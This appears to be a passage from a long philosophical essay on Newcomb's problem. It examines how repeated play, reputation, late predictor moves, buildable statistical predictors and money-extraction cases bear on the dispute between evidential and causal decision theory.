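A δ above 0.001 makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but not the only one. In the full version of the folk theorem, players who are patient enough can sustain any combination of average payoffs that they could produce and that gives each of them more than the worst the other can force on them. Fudenberg and Maskin show that in a two-player game, this requires only punishments that the punisher would be willing to carry out.

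With Newcomb's money, the worst your partner can do is hold you to $1,000 a round, since you can always take that much. So the theorem covers some very lopsided outcomes as well as the one in which you both average a million. For example, you might leave the $1,000 in every round while your partner leaves it only once in every 500, giving you an average of $2,000 a round. If your partner would otherwise never leave it again, and you are patient enough, you do better by accepting this.

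In Newcomb's problem, this is equivalent to one-boxing every time and finding the box empty in 499 rounds out of 500, so the other player is not an accurate predictor.

Permanent defection is also an equilibrium for any value of δ, just as permanent two-boxing can be against an accurate forecaster. The folk theorem shows only that one-boxing can be part of an equilibrium. Schmidt-Petri concludes that you *should* take one box if the game repeats indefinitely, so he also needs a reason to expect the players to reach the cooperative equilibrium.

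The obvious reason for mutual cooperation is that both players prefer it, and they would presumably agree to it if they could talk beforehand. But a player who is convinced that her partner will always defect gains nothing by cooperating alone. Both would be better off with different expectations, but that doesn't change the ones they have.

### Explaining the predictor's success

Schmidt-Petri also offers an explanation of the predictor's record. He argues that if both players want to maximize their payoffs and face the same incentives, they will behave alike, whether they play once or repeatedly, so it is no surprise that the prediction matches the choice. This gives him an answer to people who reject the problem because they think no such predictor could exist, since the predictor can succeed without anything supernatural happening.

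He is right that an excellent record doesn't require special powers. If everyone who faces the boxes only once takes both, a predictor that always forecasts two-boxing will never make a mistake, even if it knows nothing about the individuals.

But then the record doesn't create Newcomb's problem. This predictor is certain to forecast two-boxing whatever you do, so its accuracy is 1 if you take both boxes and 0 if you take one. The average, 0.5, is just under Lewis's threshold of 0.5005, so EDT recommends two-boxing as well. EDT and CDT can disagree only if you believe the predictor is more likely to have forecast one-boxing if you one-box than if you two-box, and an account on which everybody does the same thing gives you no reason to believe that.

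Gardner's correspondents faced the same payoffs on paper but still divided into one-boxers and two-boxers. A predictor that can tell the two groups apart must therefore be detecting some difference between the people.

A defender of the symmetry argument could reply that your partner reasons as you do and will reach the same conclusion, so whichever choice you make is evidence about your partner's. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the two of you think alike, and shared incentives don't guarantee that. Suppose the payoffs lead any rational player to defect and you find yourself cooperating. You should probably infer that you made a mistake, and you have no reason to think your partner made the same one. Lewis mentions partners who are alike because both are rational, and others who are alike because they are prone to the same kinds of irrationality. A predictor would also need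 something like the second kind of likeness to predict your mistakes. It then begins to look like a predictor that simulates you or reads your dispositions, and the appeal to shared incentives was supposed to make that kind of predictor unnecessary.

Repetition weakens the symmetry argument further. In the equilibrium where your partner cooperates once in 500 rounds, the players hardly ever behave alike, even though their payoffs are symmetric.

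### What the predictor wants

A partner in a Prisoner's Dilemma would like a million dollars, but it isn't clear what the predictor in Newcomb's problem would like. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, argues that only some versions of the problem are Prisoner's Dilemmas. In those versions, it is an equilibrium for the chooser to take both boxes and the predictor to predict this, but both would prefer that the chooser take one box and the predictor foresee it. Sobel had already argued that, conversely, only some Prisoner's Dilemmas are a pair of Newcomb problems side by side.

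If the Being only wants to be right, it is equally happy to correctly predict a two-boxer or a one-boxer. You would much rather be the one-boxer with a million, but the Being gains nothing more from that outcome, so this version fails Sobel's condition.

The Being would need stranger motives to play the part of a prisoner. A prisoner does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the Being would have to prefer leaving the box empty even when you were going to take only that box, perhaps because the million is its own money. It would also have to want you to leave the $1,000 so much that it would pay the million if that were the only way to get you to do so. In a single round, a Being with these motives would leave the box empty for everybody, and its forecasts about one-boxers would all be wrong.

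The repeated-game argument can survive this objection if it gives up the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, describe a game that resembles Newcomb's problem more closely. A firm decides whether to put high or low effort into its product. Each period a new customer, without seeing the effort, orders either a customized or a standard version. The firm's payoff comes first in each pair:

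| | Customized | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The firm always gains 1 by choosing low effort, just as you always gain $1,000 by taking the second box. The customer wants the order to match the effort, much as the Being wants its forecast to match your choice. With one customer, the only equilibrium is low effort and a standard product. If the firm faces an endless series of customers and is patient enough, its average payoff in equilibrium can be anything between 1 and 2.

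A series of forecasters who care only about being right could therefore support one-boxing in the same way. Each fills the box if you have never taken both. If you have, each leaves it empty because they expect you to take both again, not to punish you. In the resulting equilibrium, their forecasts are correct. The condition for one-boxing is still δ ≥ r/R, since your payoffs haven't changed.

So repetition can matter even if the predictor doesn't have a prisoner's payoffs, but only if it responds to what you have done. The machine in Lewis's most general version may not. If a machine scans you once and then fills the boxes permanently, the theorems about repeated games don't apply to your choice.

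### Reputation in place of a contract

The forecasters in the last example could just as well have expected two-boxing from the start, so the problem of too many equilibria remains. Game theorists' work on reputation offers a way to deal with it.

Mailath and Samuelson distinguish two ways in which game theorists use the word "reputation". Sometimes it is only a label for an equilibrium, as when players who have always cooperated are said to have a reputation for cooperating, which the first to defect loses. In this sense, reputation adds nothing to the analysis. However often a firm has worked hard, the theory gives customers no reason to think it more likely to work hard now than at the beginning. In the other sense, your reputation is what people believe about the kind of player you are, and they revise that belief as they watch you. They must therefore start out with some doubt about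 what kind of player you are.

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that a little doubt about the other player can have a large effect, even when everyone knows which round is the last. In their model, one player, Column, thinks there is a small chance, ε, that the other player, Row, can play only tit-for-tat. Otherwise, Row is a rational player who wants the highest total payoff.

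If a rational Row ever departs from tit-for-tat, he shows Column that he is rational. Backward induction then applies to the rest of the game, and both players defect until the end. When many rounds remain, Row would lose far more from this than he could gain by defecting once, so he imitates a tit-for-tat player. Column can therefore expect the same treatment from a real tit-for-tat player and from an imitator, and has good reason to cooperate with either. Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects stays below a limit that depends on ε and the payoffs, however long the game is.

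If we use the dollar amounts from Newcomb's problem in their formula and set ε at 1 percent, a rational Row is sure to imitate tit-for-tat as long as more than about 203 rounds remain. In a 1,000-round game, Row would do so for nearly the first 800 rounds. Kreps and colleagues point out that their limits are loose, so cooperation could last considerably longer. Andreoni and Miller tested the model experimentally in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and reported that it seemed to predict the subjects' play well.

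Even if Column knows that Row is rational, Row may not be sure that Column knows. Row will then still try to pass for a tit-for-tat player, and Column will pretend to be taken in, because the pretence is profitable for both of them. The same can happen with doubts about what Row knows about what Column knows, and so on at higher levels. Both players defect in every round only when Row's rationality is common knowledge.

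The weakness of this model is that its result depends on which eccentric Column has in mind. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, gives the example of an established firm facing a series of possible competitors. A small chance that the firm always fights newcomers can keep them out, while a small chance that it always gives in has no effect. Fudenberg and Maskin prove more generally that a tiny probability of the right eccentricity can restore any outcome the folk theorem allows. A critic could therefore say that Kreps and colleagues get cooperation because they assume a cooperative eccentric.

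### At most six empty boxes

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, found a result that is much less sensitive to this choice. One long-lived player meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and has seen all the earlier play. If the opponents give any positive probability to her being someone who always performs the act she would most like to commit to, then in every equilibrium a sufficiently patient player gets nearly as much as she would by actually committing. This holds even if the opponents think she might be unusual in many other ways.

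In Newcomb's problem, the player would most like to commit to one-boxing. Suppose that each forecaster wants to be right and fills the box only if one-boxing seems more likely than not. The first forecaster thinks there is a 1 percent chance that she is a committed one-boxer, who takes one box every time regardless of what she finds. She isn't one, but she decides to act like one.

If she one-boxes and finds the box empty, the forecaster must have put the chance of her one-boxing at 50 percent or less. A committed one-boxer was certain to one-box, so by Bayes' rule the probability that she is committed is divided by that chance, which at least doubles it. Starting from 1 percent, it can rise to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 percent. A seventh doubling would take it above 100 percent, so she can never find more than six empty boxes. Wolitzky gives the general formula, which here comes to ln 0.01/ln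 0.5, or about 6.6.

Even a very small starting probability does little harm. The last column of this table compares steady one-boxing with the $1,000 a round that a known two-boxer gets, assuming the worst case, in which all the empty boxes come first.

| Initial chance that she is a committed one-boxer | Most empty boxes | One-boxing is sure to pay better when δ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 0.32 |
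| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19 | 0.70 |

These thresholds are much higher than 0.001 because she may have to give up several thousand dollars before she sees her first million. That initial loss serves the same purpose as the contract that a two-boxer would like to sign before the forecast. But a contract changes what she will want to do when the time comes, whereas a reputation leaves the $1,000 as tempting as ever and gives her a causal reason in each round not to take it.

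The doubling argument also rules out the equilibrium in which she two-boxes forever. If ordinary players always took both boxes, one round of one-boxing would convince every later forecaster that she was the committed type, and they would fill the box from then on. A patient player would take that chance rather than keep two-boxing. Schmidt-Petri needed to rule out this equilibrium, and the folk theorem couldn't do that. Manea's lecture notes, *Reputation*, describe the folk theorem as "overturned" in games of this kind.

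She doesn't necessarily one-box in every round of every equilibrium, though. Wolitzky notes that the result limits how badly she can do but doesn't determine exactly what she does. The forecasters also don't have to come to believe that she is committed. They only have to expect her to one-box, which they might do because they think she is protecting her reputation.

Levine and Fudenberg add that the result needs changes when the players don't move simultaneously, because opponents may then be unable to tell some strategies apart. For example, a firm that would fight any newcomer can't show this while nobody enters. Newcomb's problem largely avoids this difficulty because the chooser can't see into the opaque box before she decides, and she has to decide in every round, so each round adds to her record.

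### Where reputation fails

The result doesn't help in the game Schmidt-Petri used, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the long-lived player faces a new partner in each round. If she convinces them all that she will leave the $1,000, each will still take theirs, because that is better for someone who plays only once. Her reputation for cooperating would earn her nothing. A reputation for one-boxing does help her against forecasters who want to be right, because they fill the box when they expect her to one-box. The best argument for his conclusion about repeated play therefore comes from a game other than the Prisoner's Dilemma.

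Making the predictor long-lived as well creates a different problem. Wolitzky explains that a patient opponent may look beyond the act he expects today and suspect that the player will behave well only until he trusts her, then turn on him. He can't learn what she would do once trusted by watching her behave well while he withholds his trust. One way to repair the result is to add enough random noise to let him see how she responds to all kinds of events. But a Being that cares only about forecasting this round correctly is easier to win over than one with long-term plans.

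Reputations can also wear out. If the forecasters see her choices only through a noisy signal, a single lapse may barely affect what they expect, so a player with a strong reputation will sometimes take both boxes. According to a theorem of Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson that Wolitzky presents, under fairly general conditions these lapses continue until her reputation for being committed disappears. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a player who discounts the future gets most of her total value from the rounds before that happens. The reputation can last if there is always a small chance that her character has changed since the forecasters last formed an opinion, or if they remember only recent rounds.

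The most serious limit on applying the reputation argument to Newcomb's problem is that reputation works by influencing someone who is unsure about you. The 1 percent in the calculation represents a forecaster's uncertainty. A predictor that reads your brain before each round doesn't have that uncertainty, so acting like a committed one-boxer won't make it think you are one. Unravelling then returns in a game with a known end, because Nozick stipulates that you know how the Being operates and that it knows you know, which is close to the common knowledge under which Kreps and colleagues get constant defection.

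When the players don't know which round is last, both the good and the bad equilibrium remain, because a run of one-boxing can't change an accurate reader's correct forecast that you will two-box. The reputation results therefore support one-boxing indefinitely against predictors that rely on your record, but they give little support for it in the cases most philosophers have had in mind, where the Being understands how the chooser thinks.

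### A game in which the Being may move last

Game theorists have also explained both answers without repetition, by treating the problem as a game with three moves. First, the Being puts either R or nothing in the opaque box. The agent then chooses without seeing inside. Finally, the Being may get a chance to see her choice and change the contents. She assigns probability c to the Being getting this chance. The Being wants only for the contents to match her choice.

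Let c be the chooser's probability that the Being gets its last move, and let x be the amount originally in the opaque box. If the Being gets that move, it will give a one-boxer R and leave a two-boxer's opaque box empty. Otherwise, x stays in the box. One-boxing is therefore worth (1 − c)x + cR, and two-boxing is worth r + (1 − c)x. The term with x is the same in both, so she should one-box when c is at least r/R. With the usual prizes, she should one-box if she thinks there is at least a 0.1 percent chance that the Being can still interfere.

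If the Being knows her c, it can work out what she will do and fill the box correctly at the start. In equilibrium it is always right, whether she takes one box or two. Its accuracy therefore gives her no reason to prefer either choice, and which one she should make depends only on c. Even a Being that knew nothing about individuals could be right 99.9 percent of the time by predicting one-boxing for everybody, if the agents' values of c were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

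Attitudes to risk complicate this. Imagine an agent who values money by the square of the amount, so that an extra $1,000 means more to her once she already has a million. If she expects an empty box at the start, she one-boxes once c reaches one in a million. If she expects a full one, she takes both boxes until c reaches about one in 500. Between those values, she would one-box if the Being began with an empty box and two-box if it began with a full one, so the Being has no first move that is sure to match her choice.

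This game relaxes the settled-box claim in roughly the way Schmidt-Petri's proposal relaxes the no-later-effects claim. In both cases, the two sides are describing different situations, and causal reasoning is enough to justify one-boxing in one of them. The game probably explains why some people take one box, since a person could easily suspect a one-in-a-thousand chance of a trick. But this explanation assumes that they don't fully accept the story. When c is zero, two-boxing is the rational choice in the model, yet an evidential decision theorist who agrees that c is zero will still take one box if she thinks the Being is reliable enough.

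### One-boxers who know they will play once

The low thresholds are the best support for Schmidt-Petri's diagnosis. Against some predictors, even a slim chance of another round justifies one-boxing. People are used to further rounds, so some one-boxers may be reacting sensibly to a possibility that Nozick left out. One could test this by telling half of a group that they will never face the boxes again and that nobody will learn what they chose. If the diagnosis is right, one-boxing should be much rarer in that half.

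The disagreement probably wouldn't vanish if everyone understood that the game is played only once, because the evidential case for taking one box doesn't depend on later rounds. Lewis describes one-boxers as believing, justifiably, that those who decline the $1,000 will probably get their millions. That belief is about the current round. Someone who holds it hasn't confused a single game with a repeated one, and she can accept everything game theorists have proved about repetition without changing her mind.

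Schmidt-Petri's answer to the one-boxer is that game theory recommends defection in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. But that recommendation comes from the dominance argument. Lewis accepted the argument in both puzzles, and he thought that two-boxers and defectors hold the same opinion, as do one-boxers and cooperators. If he was right, a one-boxer who doubts dominance reasoning in Newcomb's problem will doubt it in the Prisoner's Dilemma for the same reason, so the recommendation to defect gives her no independent reason to take both boxes.

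## The view that the single choice is unaffected

One-boxers who accept that there will be no second round still disagree with two-boxers about whether the link between choice and forecast *within* a round is a reason to leave the $1,000. On this view, that is the only question in dispute, and later rounds just add ordinary causal reasons that both sides accept.

### A secret round

Suppose a player faces two rounds. Before the first, a machine scans her brain, forecasts her choice with 90 percent accuracy, and fills the opaque box to match. In the second, a different predictor assumes she will repeat her most recent recorded choice. Normally that would be her first-round choice, but the organisers tell her, truthfully, that nobody will record the first round and that the second predictor will use an older entry. The scanner also has this information, so its forecast is still 90 percent accurate.

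The table shows how much better one-boxing is than two-boxing in the first round, without discounting. For comparison, it includes a version in which the organisers toss a coin to decide whether to fill the first box.

| What decides the first box | Theory | Choice on record | Choice secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | CDT | +$999,000 | −$1,000 |
| Scan | EDT | +$1,799,000 | +$799,000 |
| Coin | CDT and EDT | +$999,000 | −$1,000 |

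Recording the choice adds $1,000,000 to the value of one-boxing under either theory. With the scanner, the theories differ by $800,000 whether the choice is recorded or secret. This difference is (2p − 1)R, where p is the scanner's accuracy, and it doesn't depend on what happens in the second round.

If the choice goes on record, both theories recommend one box, so you can't tell from the player's behaviour which theory she follows. The secret round removes the choice's later effects and leaves the scan unchanged. A player who one-boxed only for the sake of later boxes will now take both, so if she still takes one, the scan must matter to her.

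Even with secrecy, the theories don't give different recommendations for every predictor. If the copying predictor had filled the first box as well, she would already know whether it was full from remembering her last choice. Her present choice would give her no new evidence, so EDT would also recommend two-boxing. The theories disagree only if the forecast is still correlated with her choice given everything she remembers. Long experience with a predictor makes this less likely, because she learns what it expects of her.

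The secret must also be very well kept, because CDT recommends one-boxing again if there is more than a 0.1 percent chance that her choice will reach the copying predictor. Even if no one else finds out, she will know what she chose, and a habit-reading predictor might notice a change in her character next time. The organisers can avoid both problems by putting the scanned round last. The standard single case already works like a secret round because no later round follows it, and it would be a good test of the two theories even if real life contained very few such cases.

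### Hurley on acting together

Hurley (1991), in *Newcomb's problem, prisoners' dilemma, and collective action*, offers an explanation of one-boxing's appeal that doesn't rely on later rounds. She observes that evidential reasoning applies equally well to many cases but is attractive only in some, and suggests that the attraction comes from cooperative reasoning. Two prisoners who act together have a collective causal power to bring about an outcome they agree on. People may naturally assume that they share such a power with the predictor in Newcomb's problem, but Hurley thinks this assumption is unwarranted.

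This would explain why few people are tempted to reason evidentially about Nozick's example of the man choosing a career. The man has nobody to cooperate with, since his father either carried the gene or didn't.

The idea of a shared power is especially implausible when a common cause explains both the choice and the forecast. Suppose a trait fixed in childhood inclines people to one-box, and a predictor has detected who has it and filled a hundred boxes for each of them. All the boxes stay closed until the end. As with the one-time scanner, repetition gives a player no influence over the large prizes, and she gets $100,000 more by two-boxing every time than by one-boxing every time.

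Repetition also weakens the evidential case for one-boxing. Suppose half the population has the trait, and people with it one-box 90 percent of the time, while people without it do so 10 percent of the time. A player who has one-boxed three times can be about 99.9 percent sure that she has the trait. Each further choice tells her less about the boxes, so repetition can bring an evidential reasoner closer to two-boxing.

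Hurley's explanation is tentative, and it probably fits some one-boxers better than others. Someone who one-boxes because of the evidential calculation needn't believe that she and the predictor are doing anything together.

### A predictor that someone could build

Many people distrust their judgments about Newcomb's problem because they can't imagine how the predictor would work. To address this, *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) describes a predictor that someone with enough money and few scruples could build with present technology. EDT and CDT disagree at any accuracy above 50.05 percent, so the predictor doesn't need to be nearly perfect.

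Neal's definition of a genuine Newcomb problem requires that the choice have no later effects. He thinks this probably means that nobody can take part twice.

Neal's predictor sorts people into categories using facts such as their birthplace, height, brain size and whether they have studied philosophy. In one of his examples, 5 percent of people in one group one-box, as do 55 percent in another, and the first group makes up 80 percent of the population. If the predictor forecasts the more common choice in each group, it correctly predicts 73 percent of one-boxers and 89 percent of two-boxers. If it also forecasts one-boxing for a random 13.9 percent of the larger group, it correctly predicts 77 percent of each. At that accuracy, under EDT, one-boxing has an expected value of $770,000 and two-boxing $231,000.

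The predictor must first find out how often each group one-boxes when the money is real. Neal suggests deceiving an initial sample of people into thinking they face an accurate predictor, perhaps by bribing others to pose as past participants. If the results don't support the accuracy the organisers claimed, the organisers try again with new people and a lower claim until the claimed accuracy matches the results. Neal admits that the two might never match at any figure above 50.05 percent, but he thinks this unlikely.

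An experiment from 1992 gives him some support. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and 65 percent took one box. No such program existed, but they found afterwards that a simple rule applied to those answers would have identified 70 percent of the one-boxers and 71 percent of the two-boxers. As Neal points out, they chose the rule using the same 40 people, so it would probably do worse on new ones. The stakes were also only about a dollar.

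Participants mustn't know too much about the predictor's method. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which a game show's oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is, and she knows that nearly all her fellow students take both boxes, so she can work out before she decides that the opaque box is empty. EDT then agrees with CDT. The two theories also agree for anyone who knows her own category and how often the predictor forecasts one-boxing for it.

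When participants know less than this, the theories do conflict, and Neal argues that taking both boxes is correct. The predictor filled the box, or didn't, because of facts like the participant's height and education, and leaving $1,000 behind changes none of them. He hopes that a concrete mechanism will make this clear to everyone. He also adds an "impersonal" version of the problem to connect it with the causal judgments people make in everyday decisions. He cites Shafir and Tversky's finding that people may cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma when they don't know the other player's choice, even though they would defect if they knew it, whatever it was. Some one-boxing might come from the same reaction to uncertainty.

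Neal's example makes the case for two-boxing easier to feel, because a category such as height is so much like the inherited gene in Nozick's story. It is less clear that it adds a new argument. An evidential decision theorist never thought that her choice would change her height. She can accept Neal's whole account of the mechanism and still prefer the option that is worth $539,000 more by her calculation. But she and her opponents can no longer dismiss the conflict as something that arises only with magical predictors. (Neal treats nearly perfect prediction separately, since he thinks it would require simulating the participant's thoughts, and there he argues that CDT itself recommends one box.)

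### Whether the winnings can decide

One-boxers sometimes ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so smart. Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He argued that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in their boxes when they chose.

Lewis concluded, with regret, that one-boxers couldn't accept this reply too. If they could, everyone could agree that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich, whatever the correct theory of rationality is. But suppose a predictor announces that he will leave a million for anyone he expects to make the choice that *EDT* counts as irrational. The announcement contradicts itself whatever EDT recommends. If the irrational choice is one-boxing, one-boxing becomes excellent evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it after all. The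 same happens if it is two-boxing. If EDT is indifferent between them, the predictor leaves nothing for anybody, and two-boxing wins by $1,000, so EDT isn't indifferent.

On the one-boxers' theory, nobody can be sure when choosing that the irrational option is the one that comes with the riches. One-boxers can therefore consistently believe that foreseeable riches are a sign of rationality. Two-boxers can consistently deny this, and Lewis called the result a standoff.

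It might seem that a long series of rounds would break the standoff, since luck would even out. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, explores this in a dialogue between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe, who face a predictor that is 90 percent reliable. Erica points out that she would average far more per round than Chloe, and Chloe objects that Erica would have more money in front of her. The averages look different if you also ask how each choice would have done with the other player's boxes:

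| Whose boxes | Average from one-boxing | Average from two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| A steady one-boxer's | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| A steady two-boxer's | $100,000 | $101,000 |

Erica compares the top left figure with the bottom right, while Chloe compares the figures within each row, where two-boxing is always $1,000 ahead. More rounds make all four averages more certain, but they don't show which comparison is right. In Gallow's dialogue, Chloe comes to the view that rationality shows in the wealth a person creates over the long run, rather than in the wealth she ends up with.

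Arif Ahmed and Huw Price are among those who defend EDT by arguing that one-boxing has a better average return. Neal quotes their claim and notes that the argument seems to apply just as well to a predictor that is 51 percent reliable. He is right, although one-boxers would then average only about 4 percent more than two-boxers.

Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, thinks all arguments of this kind beg the question. If a host serves a five-star dinner to people who have endorsed CDT and rotten meat to people who have endorsed EDT, the better meals are no evidence for CDT, because the guests had different choices. So the two sides need to agree on when two people face the *same* choice. Ahmed groups people by the information they have when they choose, which puts all the players in Newcomb's problem together. Schwarz groups them by everything relevant that is outside their control, including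 the contents of the box. He admits he has no neutral justification for his grouping, but he thinks Ahmed has none either. *Richness and rationality* also argues that comparing riches doesn't resolve the debate about CDT.

### Baseball bets that EDT loses

If long-run winnings were decisive, they would also count against EDT. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, describes a series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, in which the Yankees win 90 percent of the time. Before each game, you must choose one of two bets:

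| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Betting on the Yankees gains 70 cents a game on average, and betting on the Red Sox loses 70 cents, so both theories would recommend the Yankees without further information. But just before you choose, a perfect predictor of your bets and the games announces whether you will win or lose your next bet.

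Suppose a predictor tells an evidential bettor that she will lose her next bet. Losing a bet on the Yankees would cost her $2 and losing a bet on the Red Sox only $1, so she bets on the Red Sox. If the predictor tells her that she will win, a bet on the Yankees would win her $1 and a bet on the Red Sox $2, so she also bets on the Red Sox. Over 100 typical games, the Yankees win 90, so she loses 90 bets, wins 10, and finishes $70 down. A causal bettor knows that her bet can't affect who wins the game, so she bets on the Yankees whatever the predictor announces and finishes $70 up.

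Both bettors could have watched the same 100 games, so the evidential bettor can't complain that she had worse games to bet on. The predictor did tell her 90 times that she would lose, and told the causal bettor so only 10 times, but that was only because they bet differently.

According to Schwarz, Ahmed replies that an outcome is foreseeable only if the agent can foresee it from her evidence *when she chooses*. Once she has heard that she will win, she can foresee that the Red Sox bet will pay more, so she is not choosing an option that she expects to leave her poorer. This fits with Lewis's result, which also concerned what a person can be sure of at the time of choice.

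Schwarz accepts that the bettor doesn't foreseeably do worse in that sense, but asks why that sense should matter. EDT itself judges a choice by its expected payoff given the act and the evidence at the time, so an argument for EDT that depends on this standard is circular. The simpler argument from imagined repetitions of Newcomb's problem didn't seem circular in this way, but anyone who uses it should count the baseball results as well.

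Schwarz's objection seems right. An evidential bettor would agree beforehand that the announcements will hurt her and would pay up to $1.40 a game for earplugs, much as a two-boxer would pay to bind herself before the scan. Each theory has cases in which its followers wish, in advance, that they were going to choose differently. So a long series of Newcomb problems or baseball bets cannot settle what to do in the single case unless one first decides which series is relevant.

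### Offers that take money from causal reasoners

In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer never loses money. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) designed a case in which a causal decision theorist voluntarily loses money. A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Buyer and seller both believe that her predictions are right 75 percent of the time.

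Whichever box he buys has only a 25 percent chance of containing $3. It is worth 75 cents on average, so he loses 25 cents on average by buying it, and EDT recommends buying nothing.

CDT values each box using the buyer's probability that it is full *before* he treats his purchase as evidence. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy B1 or B2, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. B1 is full with probability p₀ + p₂, and B2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These sum to 1 + p₀, so at least one box has a 50 percent or greater chance of being full. That box seems to be worth at least $1.50, which would give him an expected profit of at least 50 cents, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

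Oesterheld and Conitzer turn the expected loss into a certain one by adding an earlier decision. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her 20 cents. He can't commit on Monday to refusing on Tuesday, and he expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so CDT recommends paying. He is then certain to lose 20 cents, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. An evidential reasoner on Monday who expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay, so the loss results from the buyer's expectation that he will buy a box.

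### How a causal decision theorist can respond

A causal decision theorist could deny that the seller can predict him. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that she needs only a slight advantage over chance. If she is right 51 percent of the time, she can still profit by putting any amount between $2 and about $2.04 in the box she expects him to leave. People are usually at least that predictable. By October 2020, an online rock-paper-scissors program had reportedly won 61 percent more rounds than it had lost, over some 2.2 million rounds against humans.

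The buyer could toss a coin to choose his box. Under the original offer, this would earn him 50 cents on average if the seller couldn't predict the coin. But under CDT, tossing a coin is never strictly better than simply picking a box, so the theory permits him to choose predictably and lose. The seller can also discourage coin-tossing by emptying both boxes if she sees him do it.

Another defence is that CDT should not be judged by such strange offers. This is awkward because the best-known case that distinguishes CDT from its rivals is Newcomb's problem, which is just as strange and has much the same structure.

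He could instead accept the losses and say that a person's perspective can reasonably change over time, as a two-boxer's does when the scan ends her influence over the box. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that no such event happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller has already filled the boxes by Monday and the buyer learns nothing new overnight. The Monday payment is therefore harder to defend than two-boxing.

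Changing CDT is more promising, though some changes don't help. One proposal is to choose only an act that still looks best once you know you will perform it. None of the three options passes this test when the buyer can't randomise. If he knows he will buy B1, B2 looks better, and vice versa. If he knows he will buy neither, he should buy one, because both boxes are probably full.

A more cautious version of CDT avoids the loss. The buyer might consider several sets of probabilities instead of one, including a set on which B1 is probably empty and another on which B2 is. He judges each option by the set that is worst for it, so each purchase looks like a loss and he refuses. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, because two-boxing is $1,000 better on every set of probabilities. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, and that seems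 fair. But someone can accept their criticism, adopt the cautious version, and keep two-boxing.

### A buyer who remembers his losses

Suppose the seller comes back every week and always expects the buyer to choose one of the two boxes. After 100 purchases, he has found $3 about 25 times and lost about $25 overall. We might expect him to learn from this.

However, his losses mostly confirm what he already knew, that the seller is right 75 percent of the time, so they give him no reason under orthodox CDT to refuse the next offer. As long as he trusts the seller to follow her rule, the chances that B1 and B2 are full still add up to at least 100 percent, so one of the boxes still looks worth buying. If he notices that he usually picks B1, he will think B2 is the better buy this week, but the seller may well have predicted that too.

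Erica and Chloe face the same difficulty in another game. A predictor that is 80 percent reliable puts $100 behind whichever of two doors it expects the player not to choose. Chloe can't decide between the doors, thinks the money is equally likely to be behind either, and so values her choice at $50. Erica points out that Chloe will average only $20 whichever door she chooses. A player with a good memory would notice that her choices bring her less than they seemed to be worth beforehand.

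The buyer is in a weaker position than a two-boxer who looks back on 100 rounds. Given the same boxes, the two-boxer can say that one-boxing would have left her $100,000 poorer, while the buyer has to admit that refusing every offer would have left him $25 richer. He can reply that refusing was never the best option, since one of the boxes always held $3, and buying the other box each week would have made him about $125. But switching wouldn't have worked as a rule, because a seller who predicted his switches equally well would have put the money in the box he switched away from.

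The buyer can learn how he will behave. Under CDT, his future purchases are like any other future events, so a device that stops him from buying for the next 100 weeks is worth up to $25 to him. Without one, he will instead pay the seller 20 cents a week to stay away, losing $20 over the 100 weeks.

If the seller bases her predictions on the buyer's past choices, he has a different reason to refuse. If one refusal makes her expect another, she will fill both boxes next week, and he can then buy either one for a profit of $2. Refusing is therefore an investment, like one-boxing against the copying predictor. He has no such reason if the seller examines him again each week and ignores his past choices.

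An agent that repeated whatever had paid best on average would stop buying, since refusing costs nothing and buying loses 25 cents on average. The same rule would lead it to one-box in Newcomb's problem after enough rounds had shown it the average payoff of each choice. A two-boxer who wants to learn from the seller but not from the predictor therefore has to explain why the two cases differ. On the cautious version of CDT, they differ because two-boxing is better whatever the opaque box holds, whereas buying B1 or B2 is better than refusing only if that box is full.

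## The view that one should act on the best policy even once

The buyer who pays a seller to stay away and the two-boxer who would sign a contract before the scan both expect to make a later choice that they would pay now to prevent. Some philosophers and decision theorists think that neither should need to pay. On their view, if you would have wished to bind yourself to an act, that act is the rational one when the time comes, even though nothing binds you and no later round will reward you. They think you should find the best policy, a rule for what to do in each situation that may arise, and then follow it.

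### A disposition that others can see

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier compared two kinds of player in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. A straightforward maximizer does whatever will give her the highest payoff, given what she expects the other player to do, so she always defects. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, as long as this leaves her better off than if both players defected. She defects against everyone else.

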